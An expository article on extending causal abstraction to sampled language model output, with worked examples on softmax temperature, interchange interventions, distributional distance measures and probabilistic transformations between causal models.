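# Probabilistic causal abstraction for sampled language model text

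## Causal models, abstraction and sampled text

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model, with a handful of variables that a person can follow, faithfully describes what a much more complicated system computes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, use it to test claims such as "this network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third". *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard form of the theory for neural networks. It leaves out probability because the networks it covers are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Language models in everyday use will usually produce different texts from the same prompt, because a random draw determines each piece of the text. Probabilistic causal abstraction is the attempt to extend the theory to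 such text.

### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are units such as a word or part of a word. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation in a short set of equations. In these equations, the network takes in the prompt and the text produced so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate procedure, the sampler, draws one token according to those probabilities. The token is added to the text, and the network takes in the longer text at the next step. Generation ends when the sampler draws a special end-of-text token.

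One run of the network from text to output is a forward pass. It yields a score for each possible next token, the token's logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, a positive number that the user or developer chooses, the probability of token i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that only three tokens are in play, "blue", "purple" and "green", with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 they are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order of the tokens never changes, but the odds between them do: the odds of "blue" against "purple" are exp(1/T), which is 7.4 to 1 at the low temperature and only 1.6 to 1 at the high one. Many systems also discard the least likely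 tokens before drawing, for instance by keeping only the k most probable.

The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero. By convention, "temperature 0" means the sampler always takes the token with the highest logit. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, describes a language model run this way as just a function from prompts to texts, though he adds that this holds only approximately.

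The forward pass is deterministic, so the same text and weights give the same logits. The same logits and temperature then give the same probabilities, and randomness enters only when the sampler draws a token. Each drawn token becomes part of the input at the next step, so two runs that differ in a single token give the network different inputs from then on and can produce very different texts.

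In practice, commercial services return varying texts even at temperature 0, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give slightly different logits. With exactly the same batch of requests, the forward pass gives the same result. This variation is an engineering fault, and the post shows how to remove it. The trouble for causal abstraction comes from the sampler's randomness, which is there by design.

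### Causal models and Pearl's three levels

A causal model is a set of variables, some of which have mechanisms. A mechanism is a function that computes a variable's value from the values of its direct causes. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) calls a variable endogenous if a mechanism inside the model sets it, and exogenous if its causes lie outside the model. Its simplest example is a game with two dice. The numbers on the dice, U1 and U2, are exogenous, and each takes the values 1 to 6 with equal probability. The endogenous variables are the sum, X = U1 + U2, and the difference, Y = U1 − U2, so the values of U1 and U2 determine both.

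An intervention replaces a mechanism. Setting X to 2 means replacing the rule "X = U1 + U2" with "X = 2" and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This differs from learning that X is 2. If the dice sum to 2, both show 1, so their difference is certainly 0. Setting X to 2 doesn't affect the dice, so their difference is still 0 with probability 1/6.

Language models mostly fit this scheme. The prompt is exogenous. The activations (the internal numbers that the network computes on the way from text to logits) and the next-token distribution are endogenous, so a researcher can overwrite one activation and let the rest of the forward pass run. The drawn token is harder to classify because the text alone doesn't determine it, and researchers disagree about where the causal model should represent the randomness. As a result, this literature uses "exogenous" both for inputs that an experimenter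 chooses and for noise outside anyone's control.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels: observation, intervention and counterfactual. Chatzi and colleagues illustrate text generation with an example that can also illustrate all three levels. A user asks a model for its favourite colour, and the model answers blue, the colour of the sea.

Observational questions are about which features occur together in the texts a model produces. For example, most answers to the colour prompt that mention the sea presumably also name blue, so someone who saw only the word "sea" could make a good guess at the colour.

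Interventional questions are about what happens when somebody sets a variable from outside. If a researcher forces the word "sea" into the second sentence, the colour in the first sentence does not change, because later tokens do not cause earlier ones. If the researcher changes "blue" to "purple" and lets the model continue, the later text can change. In the illustration, the new continuation is a thank-you to the user for asking, followed by the same question in return. But the change of colour may not be why the sea disappeared. The sea also disappears when the researcher keeps "blue" and resamples the text after it, because the sampler has drawn again.

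A counterfactual question is about one particular run. Given that the model answered "blue" and then mentioned the sea, what would it have generated if the colour had been purple and everything else, including the sampler's random draws, had been the same? In the illustration, it would have generated that purple is the colour of lavender. The sentence has the same structure, and only the part that depends on the colour changes.

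Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, argue that interpretability researchers often blur this last distinction. An intervention produces new samples from an altered model, and these are not tied to any text the original model produced. They also point out that observational and interventional questions depend only on each token's probability, while counterfactual questions also depend on how the sampler draws tokens. Two causal models can agree on every interventional distribution (the distribution over outcomes after somebody has set some variables) and still give different counterfactuals. Experiments can't answer counterfactual questions in medicine because, as Bareinboim and colleagues note, nobody can revive a patient who died untreated and try the drug. Counterfactuals are easier to test in a language model, since a program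 can store the sampler's random numbers and reuse them.

### The abstraction condition

Causal abstraction relates two causal models of the same system. The low-level model is the detailed one, here the network with all its activations, and the high-level model is the proposed explanation. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) traces the idea to work by Rubenstein and colleagues in 2017 and by Beckers and Halpern in 2019, which Geiger and others then turned into experiments on neural networks. Geiger and colleagues' 2025 paper mentions the example of a computer, which can be described as hardware operating on bits of memory or as a program in assembly code. Both descriptions can be accurate, though the program leaves out most of the hardware detail.

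Two maps connect the models. The abstraction map τ translates a complete state of the low-level model into a state of the high-level model. It usually throws a great deal away: many neurons may have no high-level counterpart, and a whole group of neurons may correspond to one variable. A companion map, ω, translates interventions. It pairs each low-level intervention i that has a high-level meaning with the matching high-level intervention ω(i). Write L for the low-level model, H for the high-level model, and Solve(L_i) for the state that L reaches after intervention i. Then H is an abstraction of L under these maps if, for every i that ω covers,

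τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

One can intervene on the network, let it run and translate the outcome into a high-level state, or translate the intervention first and apply it to the high-level model. Causal abstraction requires both procedures to give the same high-level state. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes this condition in much the same terms. The condition covers interventions on internal variables as well as ordinary inputs, so a high-level model can predict every answer that a network gives and still fail to meet it.

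The usual test is the interchange intervention, which is simple enough to do by hand. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) take a network that adds three digits x, y and z. They hypothesize that it first computes S1 = x + y, keeps z separate as w, and then outputs S1 + w. They also suppose that the activations at a location L1 in the network hold the value of S1.

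In this example, the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). On the base input, the high-level model computes S1 = 3 and w = 3 and outputs 6. On the source input, it computes S1 = 9. When the model is run on the base input again with S1 set to 9, w is still 3, so the output is 12, which is the prediction for the network. To test it, the researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and copies the activations at L1. The researcher then runs the network on (1, 2, 3), pastes in the copied activations at L1 and lets the forward pass finish. The map ω pairs the pasting with "set S1 to 9", and τ maps the output neuron's activation to a number. If that number is 12, the high-level model and the network agree on the output for this pair of inputs.

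A rival network that holds only x at L1 and adds y and z elsewhere would pass an ordinary test, because it gets all 1,000 possible sums right, including 6 for (1, 2, 3). Under the swap, though, it replaces the 1 with a 4 and outputs 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, which differs from the hypothesis's prediction. Not every swap reveals the difference. With (7, 2, 6) as the source, the hypothesis and the rival network both give 7 + 2 + 3 = 12. This is why Geiger, Lu and colleagues require the equality to hold for every pair of inputs, a million ordered pairs in this small task, and require a matching result for w at its own location.

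Trained networks seldom pass every swap, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the two models give the same output. There is also usually no tidy location such as L1 to swap. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how a Llama language model does addition, searches for a small subspace of the activations, a set of directions that may involve many neurons, and performs the swap there.

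### What counts as the same result

The addition network outputs a number, so it is clear what "the same output" means, but a language model's forward pass ends in logits, and researchers must choose a rule for turning them into an answer. In their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues work through a network that judges whether two pairs of shapes either both match or both fail to match. It has one logit for True and one for False, and τ translates the state as True whenever the True logit is larger, which is the rule a sampler follows at temperature 0. If the True logit leads by 1, the translated answer is always True, but a sampler at T = 1 would draw False in about 27 per cent of runs. The abstraction may therefore hold perfectly for the network and still be wrong about more than a quarter of the answers a user sees.

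If the sampler belongs to the system under study, the equation must be reinterpreted, and there are at least three ways to do so. The first is to require the same token. Suppose that after some intervention the network and the high-level model both give "blue" a probability of 0.6 and "purple" 0.4. If each samples independently, they produce the same token with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Even a perfect copy of the network would fail to match the original nearly half the time in this example, so this standard is surely too strict. The second is to require the same distribution. The two models meet this requirement, but matching distributions don't explain why one particular run came out as it did. The third is to require the same token under the same noise, with both models using one stream of random numbers. This is stricter than matching distributions, since two samplers can have identical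 probabilities and still turn the same random number into different tokens.

Researchers deal with this in several ways. The most conservative approach stops before the sampler and treats the whole next-token distribution as the output of a deterministic network. Another makes both causal models probabilistic and requires their interventional distributions to agree after translation by τ; *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) gives a recent statement of this kind of abstraction. Chatzi and colleagues, and independently Ravfogel and colleagues, add the sampler's noise to the model as an exogenous variable, which makes the token a function of the distribution and the noise. Beckers objects that this noise is not part of what a language model is meant to be, and instead represents each token as inherently random, with no hidden variable determining it. Researchers studying long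 chains of reasoning use a larger unit, the rollout, which is one complete text sampled from a given starting point. They estimate the effect of a change by resampling many rollouts with and without it.

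## Treating the output distribution as the result of a deterministic network

The simplest way to handle the sampler is to leave it out and use the vector of next-token probabilities as the output variable of an ordinary causal model. This vector plays the same role as the number 12 in the addition example. The forward pass is deterministic, so the same text always gives the same vector. Each intervention on the activations also produces exactly one vector, so the abstraction condition applies unchanged. This is why Geiger and colleagues can leave probability out of their theory.

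There are strong reasons to treat the output distribution as the result of a deterministic network. The sampler is a few lines of code that people wrote and already understand, so the network is the part that needs explaining. The sampler receives only the network's scores for the possible next tokens, so an explanation that gives the right probabilities covers everything the network contributes to the next token. Testing also takes little computation. One forward pass gives the exact probability of a token such as "yes", whereas if that probability is 0.7, a researcher would need about 2,100 samples to estimate it with a standard error of 0.01. However, the approach covers only one token at a time, and errors may build up over a long text.

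### Approximate abstraction

Since trained networks seldom meet the exact abstraction condition everywhere, Geiger and colleagues also define an approximate version. It needs a function Sim that compares two high-level states and returns a number, a probability distribution P over interventions, and a statistic S, such as the mean, that condenses many comparisons into one figure. With L, H, τ and ω as before, the degree of approximation is

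S over I ~ P of Sim( τ(Solve(L_I)), Solve(H_ω(I)) )

The researcher draws an intervention I from P, applies I to the network, and applies the translation of I to the high-level model H. They then compare the two resulting states with Sim and summarise the results over all draws with S. If Sim measures similarity, H counts as an approximate abstraction when the value of S is above a cutoff the researcher has chosen.

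One of their examples shows how much depends on these choices. The low-level model adds any two whole numbers, the high-level model adds only multiples of ten, and the translation rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 14 and 23 the results match, since 37 rounds down to 30 and 10 + 20 is also 30. For 17 and 25 they differ by 10, because 42 rounds down to 40 while the high-level model still gives 30. This happens whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, as they do for 45 of the 100 possible pairs, so the mean distance is 4.5. The maximum distance, which Beckers and others proposed as the measure in 2019, is 10. If P included only multiples of ten, both distances would be 0.

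Interchange intervention accuracy is the special case where P ranges over interchange interventions, S is the mean, and Sim returns 1 if the network's translated output equals the high-level model's output and 0 otherwise, regardless of the internal variables. The result is the share of swaps after which the outputs agree. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy at predicting the network's output. For a language model, τ usually keeps only the top token and discards the probabilities.

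### What a top-token score misses

Suppose after some swap the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3. High-level model A predicts 0.7 for "yes", and B predicts 0.99. Both predict the right top token, so both score 100 per cent on this swap. But over 1,000 sampled answers, the network would produce "no" about 300 times, whereas B predicts about 10.

| Measure | Model A (0.7) | Model B (0.99) |
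|---|---|---|
| Top-token agreement | 100% | 100% |
| Agreement of two independent samples | 58% | 69.6% |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.29 |
| KL divergence from the network to the model, in nats | 0 | 0.78 |
| KL divergence from the model to the network, in nats | 0 | 0.31 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, in nats | 0 | 0.10 |

A top-token score can also be too harsh. If the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and a high-level model gives it 0.49, the score is zero, although the two would be almost impossible to tell apart from their samples.

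Comparing samples doesn't solve this, because independent draws often differ even when the two distributions are identical, as with "blue" and "purple" earlier. Model A's distribution matches the network's exactly, but their draws agree with probability only 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Model B's draws agree with the network's more often, with probability 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696, and a model that always answered "yes" would reach the maximum of 0.7. The score therefore ranks the overconfident model above the correct one. Using the same random numbers for the model and the network would remove the problem for A, but the comparison would then depend on the sampler again.

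Something like the gap between the top token and the distribution appears in real networks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* took activations from prompts such as "six months after August" and pasted them into plain addition prompts. Llama then tended to output the predicted answer, 14 (6 + 8). But the swap also raised the probability of 114, which occasionally overtook 14. A strict top-token score would count most of these cases as successes and a few as failures. The probabilities show the same effect in all of them, a rise in 114 that is sometimes large enough to change the top token.

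### Choosing a distance

Repairing the score requires a map τ that keeps the probabilities and a Sim that measures the distance between two distributions. P and S can stay the same. A mean distance describes the typical swap, while a maximum reveals a rare swap on which the explanation fails completely.

The high-level model must also output a distribution, but most of the algorithms that researchers test are deterministic and put all their probability on one answer. If such an algorithm answers "yes" and the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, the total variation distance is 0.3 even when the algorithm describes the network's reasoning correctly. The distance then measures how unsure the network is. Matching whole distributions therefore only makes sense when the high-level model makes some claim about where the uncertainty comes from.

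Total variation distance is the easiest measure to interpret. It lies between 0 and 1, and a value of 0.29 means that the probabilities the network and model B give to any event differ by at most 29 percentage points. If a token was equally likely to have come from either one, someone who saw it could guess its source correctly at most 64.5 per cent of the time.

KL divergence is the average log ratio between the probability the network gives to a token and the probability the high-level model gives it, over tokens that the network produces. It is much more sensitive to rare outcomes than total variation distance is. If B gave "no" a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the total variation distance would only rise from 0.29 to 0.30, but the KL divergence would rise from 0.78 to 2.15 nats. If B gave "no" a probability of zero, the KL divergence would be infinite. KL divergence also depends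 on direction. Measured from B to the network, it is only 0.31 nats in the original example, because B hardly ever produces "no", the token on which the two disagree most.

Jensen-Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences from each distribution to their midpoint, which makes it symmetric and limits it to at most ln 2, about 0.69 nats. In the example, it rises only from 0.10 to 0.12 when B's probability for "no" falls to 0.0001. It is a safe choice when either distribution may contain zeros, though its values are not very intuitive.

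The choice between total variation distance and KL divergence depends on what the explanation is for. Total variation is probably better for judging how often users will see a given answer. If a rare answer would do serious harm, an explanation shouldn't treat it as practically impossible, and KL divergence from the network to the model detects this error. A small KL divergence also guarantees a small total variation distance, because total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, but a small total variation distance doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence. The measures also differ in how errors add up when one abstraction is built on another.

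### The whole vocabulary or only the answers

A yes-or-no task involves two tokens out of a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. One can compare the full distributions, or rescale the probabilities of the answer tokens to sum to 1 and compare only those. KL divergence splits exactly into parts that show what each choice leaves out. Let p be the network's distribution and q the high-level model's, and let a and b be the total probabilities that p and q give to the answer tokens. Then

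KL(p‖q) = [a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))] + a · KL(p_ans‖q_ans) + (1 − a) · KL(p_rest‖q_rest)

where the subscripts mark the distributions within the answer tokens and within the rest, each rescaled to sum to 1. The bracket is the answer-mass term: it compares how likely the two are to give any answer at all. The last two terms compare the choices within each group, weighted by how much probability the network puts there.

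Suppose the network assigns probability 0.07 to "yes", 0.03 to "no" and the other 0.9 to tokens such as "well" or "the". A high-level model assigns 0.099 to "yes" and 0.001 to "no" and matches the network exactly on every other token. The divergence within the answers is 0.78 nats, the same as model B's, but it has a weight of only 0.1 in the full divergence, so this large error adds only 0.078 nats. Now suppose instead that the high-level model has the correct seven-to-three ratio of "yes" to "no" but gives the two answers a total probability of 0.9, where the network gives them 0.1. The divergence within the answers is then zero, although the answer-mass term alone is 1.76 nats.

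Reporting the terms separately is therefore better than choosing between the two totals. A high-level model of a yes-or-no task normally makes no predictions about the other 99,998 tokens. In that case τ can add up their probabilities into a single outcome, "other", which keeps the first two terms and drops the third.

*Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same split to diagnose an odd result. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Several methods can calculate how strongly each feature is present, and interventions based on them differ in strength as well as direction. The researchers rescaled one method's interventions to match the strength of another's, then measured how much their effects on the choice between "is" and "are"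 still differed.

They defined equal strength in several ways. On 304 new inputs to Llama-3.1-8B, matching the overall size of the change in activations left an average difference of 0.181 logit. Matching the KL divergence between the network's outputs before and after the intervention reduced the difference to 0.021. When they removed the two answer tokens and matched the KL divergence over the remaining vocabulary, it was 0.029. The reference interventions had switched the network's preferred answer on 175 of the inputs. Size matching did not reproduce 11 of these switches, full KL matching reproduced them all, and KL matching without the answer tokens missed 2.

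On a second task, a choice between "himself" and "herself", matching without the answer tokens succeeded on all 40 inputs but unexpectedly made the difference in effect larger than it was with no rescaling. In the split, the increase came from the term within the answers, which had moved further from its value under the reference intervention, while the term for the remaining vocabulary had moved closer to its own.

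These experiments compare interventions with one another and don't test a high-level model. Equal KL divergences mean only that two interventions change the output by the same amount, possibly in different ways. But the gender task gives reason to distrust any score that leaves out the tokens the explanation is about.

### How recent studies score interventions

Recent studies often use the probabilities to find an alignment and then judge it by the top token, as *Arithmetic in the Wild* does. It finds the directions to swap with distributed alignment search, using cross-entropy as the training loss. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the high-level model's answer, which equals the KL divergence from a distribution that puts all its probability on that answer. If the network gives the answer a probability of 0.7, the loss is 0.36 nats, and it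 reaches zero only at a probability of 1. Training therefore favours directions that bring this probability as close to 1 as possible after the swap, even if the network gives its answers lower probabilities in normal use.

The researchers then report interchange intervention accuracy. For example, if they swap the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", Llama should answer December. Swaps made just before a block of neurons in layer 18 succeed more than 95 per cent of the time. Just after the block, accuracy for the input month is about 80 points lower, which suggests that the network has by then combined the month with the number. An effect that large would probably show up under any reasonable distance, so using the top-token score matters little here.

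The choice between scoring top tokens and comparing probabilities may matter more when methods have close scores. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) tested ways of finding two variables in Gemma-2-2B as it answered multiple-choice questions. The variables were the position of the correct option and the letter attached to it. They count a swap as successful only if the highest-logit token is the expected letter, ignoring spaces and capitals. They reject the looser rule of an existing benchmark, MIB, which accepts any continuation that contains the letter after a space. A full search with distributed alignment search scored 0.896 and took about 510 minutes. A search confined to layers picked by their own method scored 0.875 and took about 25 minutes. Top tokens don't show whether the two searches are equally close in probability, and by that measure the two-point gap might well shrink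 or reverse.

Chang and colleagues use distances between distributions to choose where in the network to look for the high-level variables. Their method records how each possible swap changes the network's output and matches these records to the variables. In a two-stage search over the original neurons, the final accuracy was 0.833 with records based on the logits of the 26 letters, 0.844 with total variation over the full vocabulary, and 0.862 with KL divergence. The letter-based results varied between runs by about 0.05, so these differences are weak evidence that one measure is better than another. In a one-stage search, accuracy was only 0.0085 with KL divergence, compared with 0.596 with the letter logits. A likely reason is that a distance measures only how far the output moved, while the letter logits also show which letter's logit rose.

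*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to explain in words the decisions of classifiers that work on images and text together. The explainer contains a copy of the classifier's final layers. Each training step makes the same interchange intervention on a random 20 per cent of the neurons in the original and the copy, and penalises the KL divergence between the two resulting distributions.

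In the paper's worked example, the original gives three classes probabilities of 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20 after the intervention, and the copy gives 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. The divergence is 0.083 nats (the paper gives 0.0361, which fits logarithms to base 10). The first class is the most probable in both cases, so a score based only on the top class would show no difference, but the KL loss would still train the copy to match the original more closely.

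The full system did best in 10 of 12 combinations of classifier and dataset on a combined measure of whether the explainer follows the classifier when its inputs change. The full system also penalizes differences between the weights, so this result is hard to attribute to the KL loss alone. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues still score the predicted classes, so their results don't show whether the probabilities match after training.

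### Whether a flexible map can fit anything

All these scores depend on the alignment map, which translates activations into new coordinates before the swap. A serious objection to causal abstraction is that a powerful enough map can make almost any algorithm fit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove this under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
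- Different inputs always give different activations, at every layer.
- From every layer, some activation leads to each possible top token.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on the freedom to choose the map. Each layer's activations still identify the input, so the map can in effect contain the algorithm, calculating every variable from those activations whether or not the network does. A swap creates combinations of values that no ordinary input produces, and the map has to assign an activation to each of them. This can be any unused activation from which the network happens to give the answer that the algorithm requires. There are uncountably many such activations and only countably many combinations, so one is always available.

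The experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that can't do the task. In one, a language model reads a text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango, which breaks off as Kristi hands it over, and the model should continue with "Juana". With non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia language models with random, untrained weights. On a task of comparing pairs, they reached over 80 per cent on small random networks.

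Matching whole distributions seems to be a defence against the theorem. The theorem translates the network's output as its top token, and the proof only needs each token to be able to rank first. To match a distribution, the map would have to produce an activation that gives exactly the required probabilities. Sutter and colleagues call it "a rather strong assumption" that every distribution can be reached. The assumption is false for ordinary language models. A few thousand numbers in the last layer determine the logits of the whole vocabulary, so most conceivable distributions can't occur, a limit known as the softmax bottleneck. An algorithm that predicts one of these unreachable distributions will fail the test whichever map is used.

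However, this protection is weaker than it sounds. In a yes-or-no task where only the two answers count, the map might need activations that give "yes" a probability of exactly 0.7, and a layer with thousands of neurons will normally have infinitely many. If there are uncountably many for each probability the algorithm specifies, the counting argument works as before. The algorithm would still need the right probabilities on ordinary inputs, where there is no swap and the map can't help, and model B would fail there if it were as overconfident as in the example. But an algorithm with correct output probabilities and invented intermediate steps could pass, so distribution matching does little to show that the intermediate variables are real, although it tests the predicted outputs more strictly.

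Restricting the map helps more with that. With linear maps, accuracy on the name task followed the network's own ability much more closely during training, and came near 100 per cent only once the network was fully trained. This doesn't prove that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. Testing on new material also helps. When the names in the test differed from those in training, the non-linear map failed to generalise and accuracy was low. A researcher who scores by KL divergence or total variation needs the same checks, and should also run the search on an untrained copy of the network, because an equally small distance there would mean that the match comes from the map rather than from anything the network has learned.

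## Abstraction between probabilistic causal models

Deterministic algorithms can't match a probability distribution, so another approach is to make both causal models probabilistic. Each model then has one distribution over its states without intervention and another for each intervention, and abstraction becomes a relation between the two families of distributions. On this view, an explanation succeeds if it predicts how often each outcome occurs after each intervention.

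### Exact transformation

The standard definition comes from Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. Let L, H, τ and ω be the two models and the two maps from before, and write P_L^i for the distribution over the states of L after intervention i. Applying τ to every state turns P_L^i into a distribution over high-level states, called the pushforward and written τ(P_L^i). It gives each high-level state the total probability of all the low-level states that τ translates into it. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every allowed intervention i,

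τ(P_L^i) = P_H^ω(i)

This is the earlier abstraction condition with distributions in place of single states. The map ω must meet two further conditions. First, every allowed high-level intervention must be the translation of some low-level one, so that all of them can be carried out. Second, ω must preserve order, where one intervention ranks below another if the second makes all the same settings and possibly more.

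One of their examples, a room with two light bulbs and a window, shows how the definition works. Three fair coin flips determine whether the first bulb is lit (B1 = 1), whether the second is lit (B2 = 1) and whether daylight comes in. The room is light (R = 1) if at least one bulb is lit or daylight comes in. Suppose the high-level model merges the bulbs into a single variable B, which is 1 if at least one bulb is lit. Then B is 1 with probability 3/4, and the room is light if B is 1 or there is daylight.

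| Low-level intervention | Probability that B = 1 | Probability that R = 1 | Matching high-level intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 | 7/8 | None |
| Switch both bulbs off | 0 | 1/2 | Set B to 0 |
| Switch the first bulb on | 1 | 1 | Set B to 1 |
| Switch the first bulb off | 1/2 | 3/4 | No match |

In the first three rows, the joint distributions of B and R also match, because the bulbs affect the room only through B. The last row has no counterpart in the high-level model, because switching off one bulb lowers the chance that B is 1 without fixing its value, while every high-level intervention on B fixes it. The merged model is therefore an exact transformation only if the list of allowed interventions excludes switching off a single bulb. Anyone who presents such a model as an explanation should publish the list with it.

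The order condition rules out a subtler mismatch. Suppose both bulbs are off in every run. The distributions would still match if ω translated "do nothing" as "set B to 0" and "switch the first bulb on" as "set B to 1". But a person can do nothing and then switch on a bulb, while "set B to 1" can't be added to "set B to 0" because the two contradict each other. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that if ω preserves order, then carrying out an intervention and then adding to it has matching effects in both models.

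Total cholesterol is a historical example of a failed merger. Researchers once treated it as a single cause of heart disease, and their experiments with diets gave conflicting results. According to the current consensus, one component, LDL, raises the risk and another, HDL, lowers it. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart. No single distribution for "set total cholesterol to this level" can match both effects.

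Merging does work in a linear case that they also analyse, where several noisy causes act on several noisy effects and the high-level model keeps only the average of each group. The averages form an exact transformation if every cause has the same total influence on the effects and each intervention on a group sets all of its members. Raising any cause by one unit then adds the same amount to the sum of the effects. LDL and HDL violate the equal-influence condition because their influences have opposite signs.

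### Matches that depend on the chosen probabilities

Beckers and Halpern (2018) object in *Abstracting Causal Models* that exact transformation is too easy to satisfy, because a convenient choice of probabilities can make unrelated models match. Suppose a model of a chess program and a model of a thermostat each give probability 1 to one setting of their exogenous variables, so that each has only one possible outcome, and the only allowed intervention is to do nothing. If τ maps every state of the chess model to the thermostat model's one outcome, the two distributions match, and the thermostat model is an exact transformation of the chess model. A second map in the opposite direction makes the chess model an exact transformation of the thermostat model.

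The trouble arises because the condition places no constraint on what H does in situations of probability zero. Beckers and Halpern therefore start from two deterministic models and let the probabilities vary. H is a uniform transformation of L if, for every distribution over L's exogenous variables, some distribution over H's exogenous variables makes H an exact transformation of L. Pairs like the chess program and the thermostat still pass, contrary to what Beckers and Halpern say, because a τ that sends every state to one outcome gives the same translated distribution whatever the probabilities are. Their final definition does exclude such a pair, since it also requires τ to reach every high-level state, and a thermostat has more than one. The bulbs pass the uniform condition, with the same three allowed interventions, even if the first bulb is lit nine times in ten or the two coins always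 land the same way.

A less artificial example shows how much stronger uniform transformation is than exact transformation. A machine tosses a fair coin and displays the result, and a switch reverses the display, so that heads appears as tails. In a simple high-level model, the machine displays the result of a fair coin and the switch does nothing. With the switch in either position, the display shows heads half the time, so this model is an exact transformation. But suppose the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The display then shows heads in 70 per cent of runs with the switch in one position and 30 per cent in the other. No distribution for the high-level coin can produce both, so the model isn't a uniform transformation.

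Beckers and Halpern prove that a condition on all distributions amounts to a condition on every single run. Suppose that L's exogenous variables take one particular setting u with certainty. Every intervention then has a certain outcome in L, and the matching distribution for H must make the translated outcome certain too. As long as the interventions are countable, at least one setting of H's exogenous variables must give the right outcome for all of them at once. Call this setting τ_U(u). Repeating the argument for every u yields a map τ_U such that

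τ(L(u, i)) = H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

for every u and every allowed i, where L(u, i) is the state that L reaches from u after intervention i. The converse is simple: if such a map exists, it carries any distribution over u across to a matching distribution for H. A high-level model that satisfies the uniform condition therefore gets each run right as well as the frequencies, and it keeps doing so however the noise is distributed, which would include every sampling temperature if temperature affects only the noise.

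Beckers and Halpern show that the researcher's freedom to choose ω, which uniform transformation still allows, can also hide real differences between models. In their example, X2 copies X1 in one model, while the two variables are unrelated in the other. If the only allowed interventions are setting X1 in the first model and setting both variables to the same value in the second, ω can pair these interventions so that every outcome matches. Each model is then a uniform transformation of the other, although X1 causes X2 in only one of them.

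They solve this by deriving ω from τ. A low-level intervention translates into a high-level one only if τ maps the states that the first permits onto exactly the states that the second permits. The states with the first bulb on map onto all the high-level states with B = 1, so switching it on translates to "set B to 1". The states with the first bulb off map onto every high-level state, so switching it off translates to "do nothing". That translation is wrong, because B is 1 half the time after the first bulb is switched off and three quarters of the time without any intervention. The researcher can still exclude the intervention from the allowed list, but can't make it fit by choosing a different translation.

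### Approximate abstraction under noise

Few useful models match exactly. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, measure how far a probabilistic high-level model falls short, using a distance d between high-level states that the researcher chooses. Their measure is

min over τ_U, max over i, of Σ_u P_L(u) · d( τ(L(u, i)), H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) )

The sum is the average distance between a translated low-level run and its paired high-level run. The researcher finds the largest such average over the allowed interventions and chooses the pairing τ_U that makes this maximum as small as possible. The pairing must map L's distribution over exogenous settings to H's.

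Suppose the high-level model of the room leaves out the window, so that R always equals B. Let d be 1 if two states differ and 0 if they are the same. With no intervention, the models' states differ only when both bulbs are off and there is daylight, which happens in 1/8 of runs. If we switch both bulbs off, the states differ whenever there is daylight, which happens in 1/2 of runs. The error is therefore 1/2, four times the error with no intervention.

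Beckers and colleagues offer alternatives to both the average and the worst case. Researchers who worry only about serious mistakes can measure how often the distance reaches some threshold. If they know how people usually carry out a high-level intervention, they can also weight the low-level versions by their probability. "Set the room to 70°F" could mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan will almost never do that. The weighted version still takes the worst high-level intervention, but it averages over the ways of carrying it out.

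They also state that the distance is zero exactly when the two models have matching distributions after every intervention. A distance of zero implies matching distributions, but the converse is false, because the coin machine has matching distributions and a large distance. If the high-level coin always agrees with the real one, the displays agree in every run with the switch in one position and in no run with the switch in the other. If it always disagrees, the results for the two positions are reversed. With d equal to 1 whenever the displays differ, the distance is 1, the largest possible value.

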